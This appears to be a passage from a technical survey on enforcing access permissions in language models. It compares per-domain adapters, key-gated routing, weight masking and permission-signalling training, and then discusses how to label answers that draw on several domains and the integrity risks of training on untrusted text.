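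More recently, in *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter per domain for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. With more than two domains, activating several adapters at once and averaging their effects caused what they call "catastrophic performance degradation". Merging the adapters beforehand worked better, but performance still fell as the number of domains grew.

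Training a new adapter on each permitted combination of domains gave the best results. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama was more accurate with the right adapter than with one for other domains. For users with access to two domains, the accuracy gap was 0.59 with combined training, 0.20 with averaging and 0.18 with merging. But n domains have up to 2ⁿ combinations, so combined training brings back much of the training that separate modules were meant to avoid.

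To audit the separation, the group activated one domain's adapter and tried to distinguish that domain's training records from another domain's by how the model scored them. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect, most results for single domains were above 0.95, which shows that the software was activating the right adapters. But a few personnel files in the Sales training data would barely change such an average, so it doesn't rule out small leaks.

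*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measure to merged adapters for the same two base models and got only about 0.61. The paper treats any score above 0.5 as a leak, so it concludes that merging gives no strong privacy guarantee. Jayaraman and colleagues treat a high score as good separation, so by their standard 0.61 means the adapters had little distinct effect. The adapters had also learned very little, since the merged Llama models answered only about 0.5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. The result is therefore weak evidence of leakage.

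*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes LOCKET, which activates an adapter only for a user with the right key. In tests with Llama-3.2-1B on a legal dataset, it always selected the adapter that matched the key. Attacks that used the wrong key to infer private data did not become more accurate as the amount of training data grew. Two adapters and the selection module increased the parameter count by at most 1.34%.

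Vanagas and colleagues restrict a single set of weights by switching off different parts of it for different users. They tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer attacks from Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM2-1.7B, not to protect particular documents. On questions not used to choose the settings, the reduction in dangerous knowledge was at most half as large, and for computer attacks it disappeared. Their guarantees hold only on average, so some questions could still get past the restriction. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that restricted knowledge is almost impossible to separate cleanly from a model's general abilities once both are in the same weights.

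Other researchers train a model to respect permissions without separating the data. In *sudoLLM*, by Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, software subtly changes each query to signal the user's rights, and the model learns to give sensitive information only when it detects the signal for an authorised user. This may reduce leaks, but it does not provide noninterference, because the restricted knowledge is still part of every computation. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) warns that models that appear to respect access limits may fail on real data or detailed policies.

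The largest models in the adapter tests had 8 billion parameters and dated from 2024, so the results show little about how well separate modules would work in the leading models of 2026.

### When permitted modules are combined

Separate modules keep Personnel data out of Ana's answer, but the answer still combines Sales and Legal data. It carries the join of their labels, so a colleague cleared only for Sales isn't allowed to read it. Separate agents with separate contexts have the same limit when one agent has to use the others' results.

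Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the list of activated modules could help trace an answer to its sources. But a system can't safely use that list to lower the answer's label. Even if the gate activates only Sales, it has compared Sales with Legal, so the choice may depend on Legal data. A strict label has to include every domain the gate compared.

For a document with several readers, Wutschitz and colleagues would let the assistant use only what all of them may read. If Ana's colleague is cleared only for Sales, the software would leave out Legal from the start. Ana must still declassify a reply to a customer that reflects the company's discount policy, whether the assistant read the policy in a memo or learned it in training.

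Users can also combine answers themselves. If one colleague has access to Sales and another to Legal, together they can learn things that neither could have got from the model alone. Vanagas and colleagues therefore require a system to check what such a group could learn together, as well as what each member could learn.

Training also creates an integrity problem. The public text used to train the base model has the least restrictive secrecy label, but strangers wrote much of it, so the worst-case rule would make every answer untrusted. Designs such as FIDES and CaMeL avoid this by treating the planning model as trusted, which in effect endorses everything it learned from. If a company trained a Sales module on its mailbox and used it to choose tool calls, it would also be endorsing the emails strangers had sent it.
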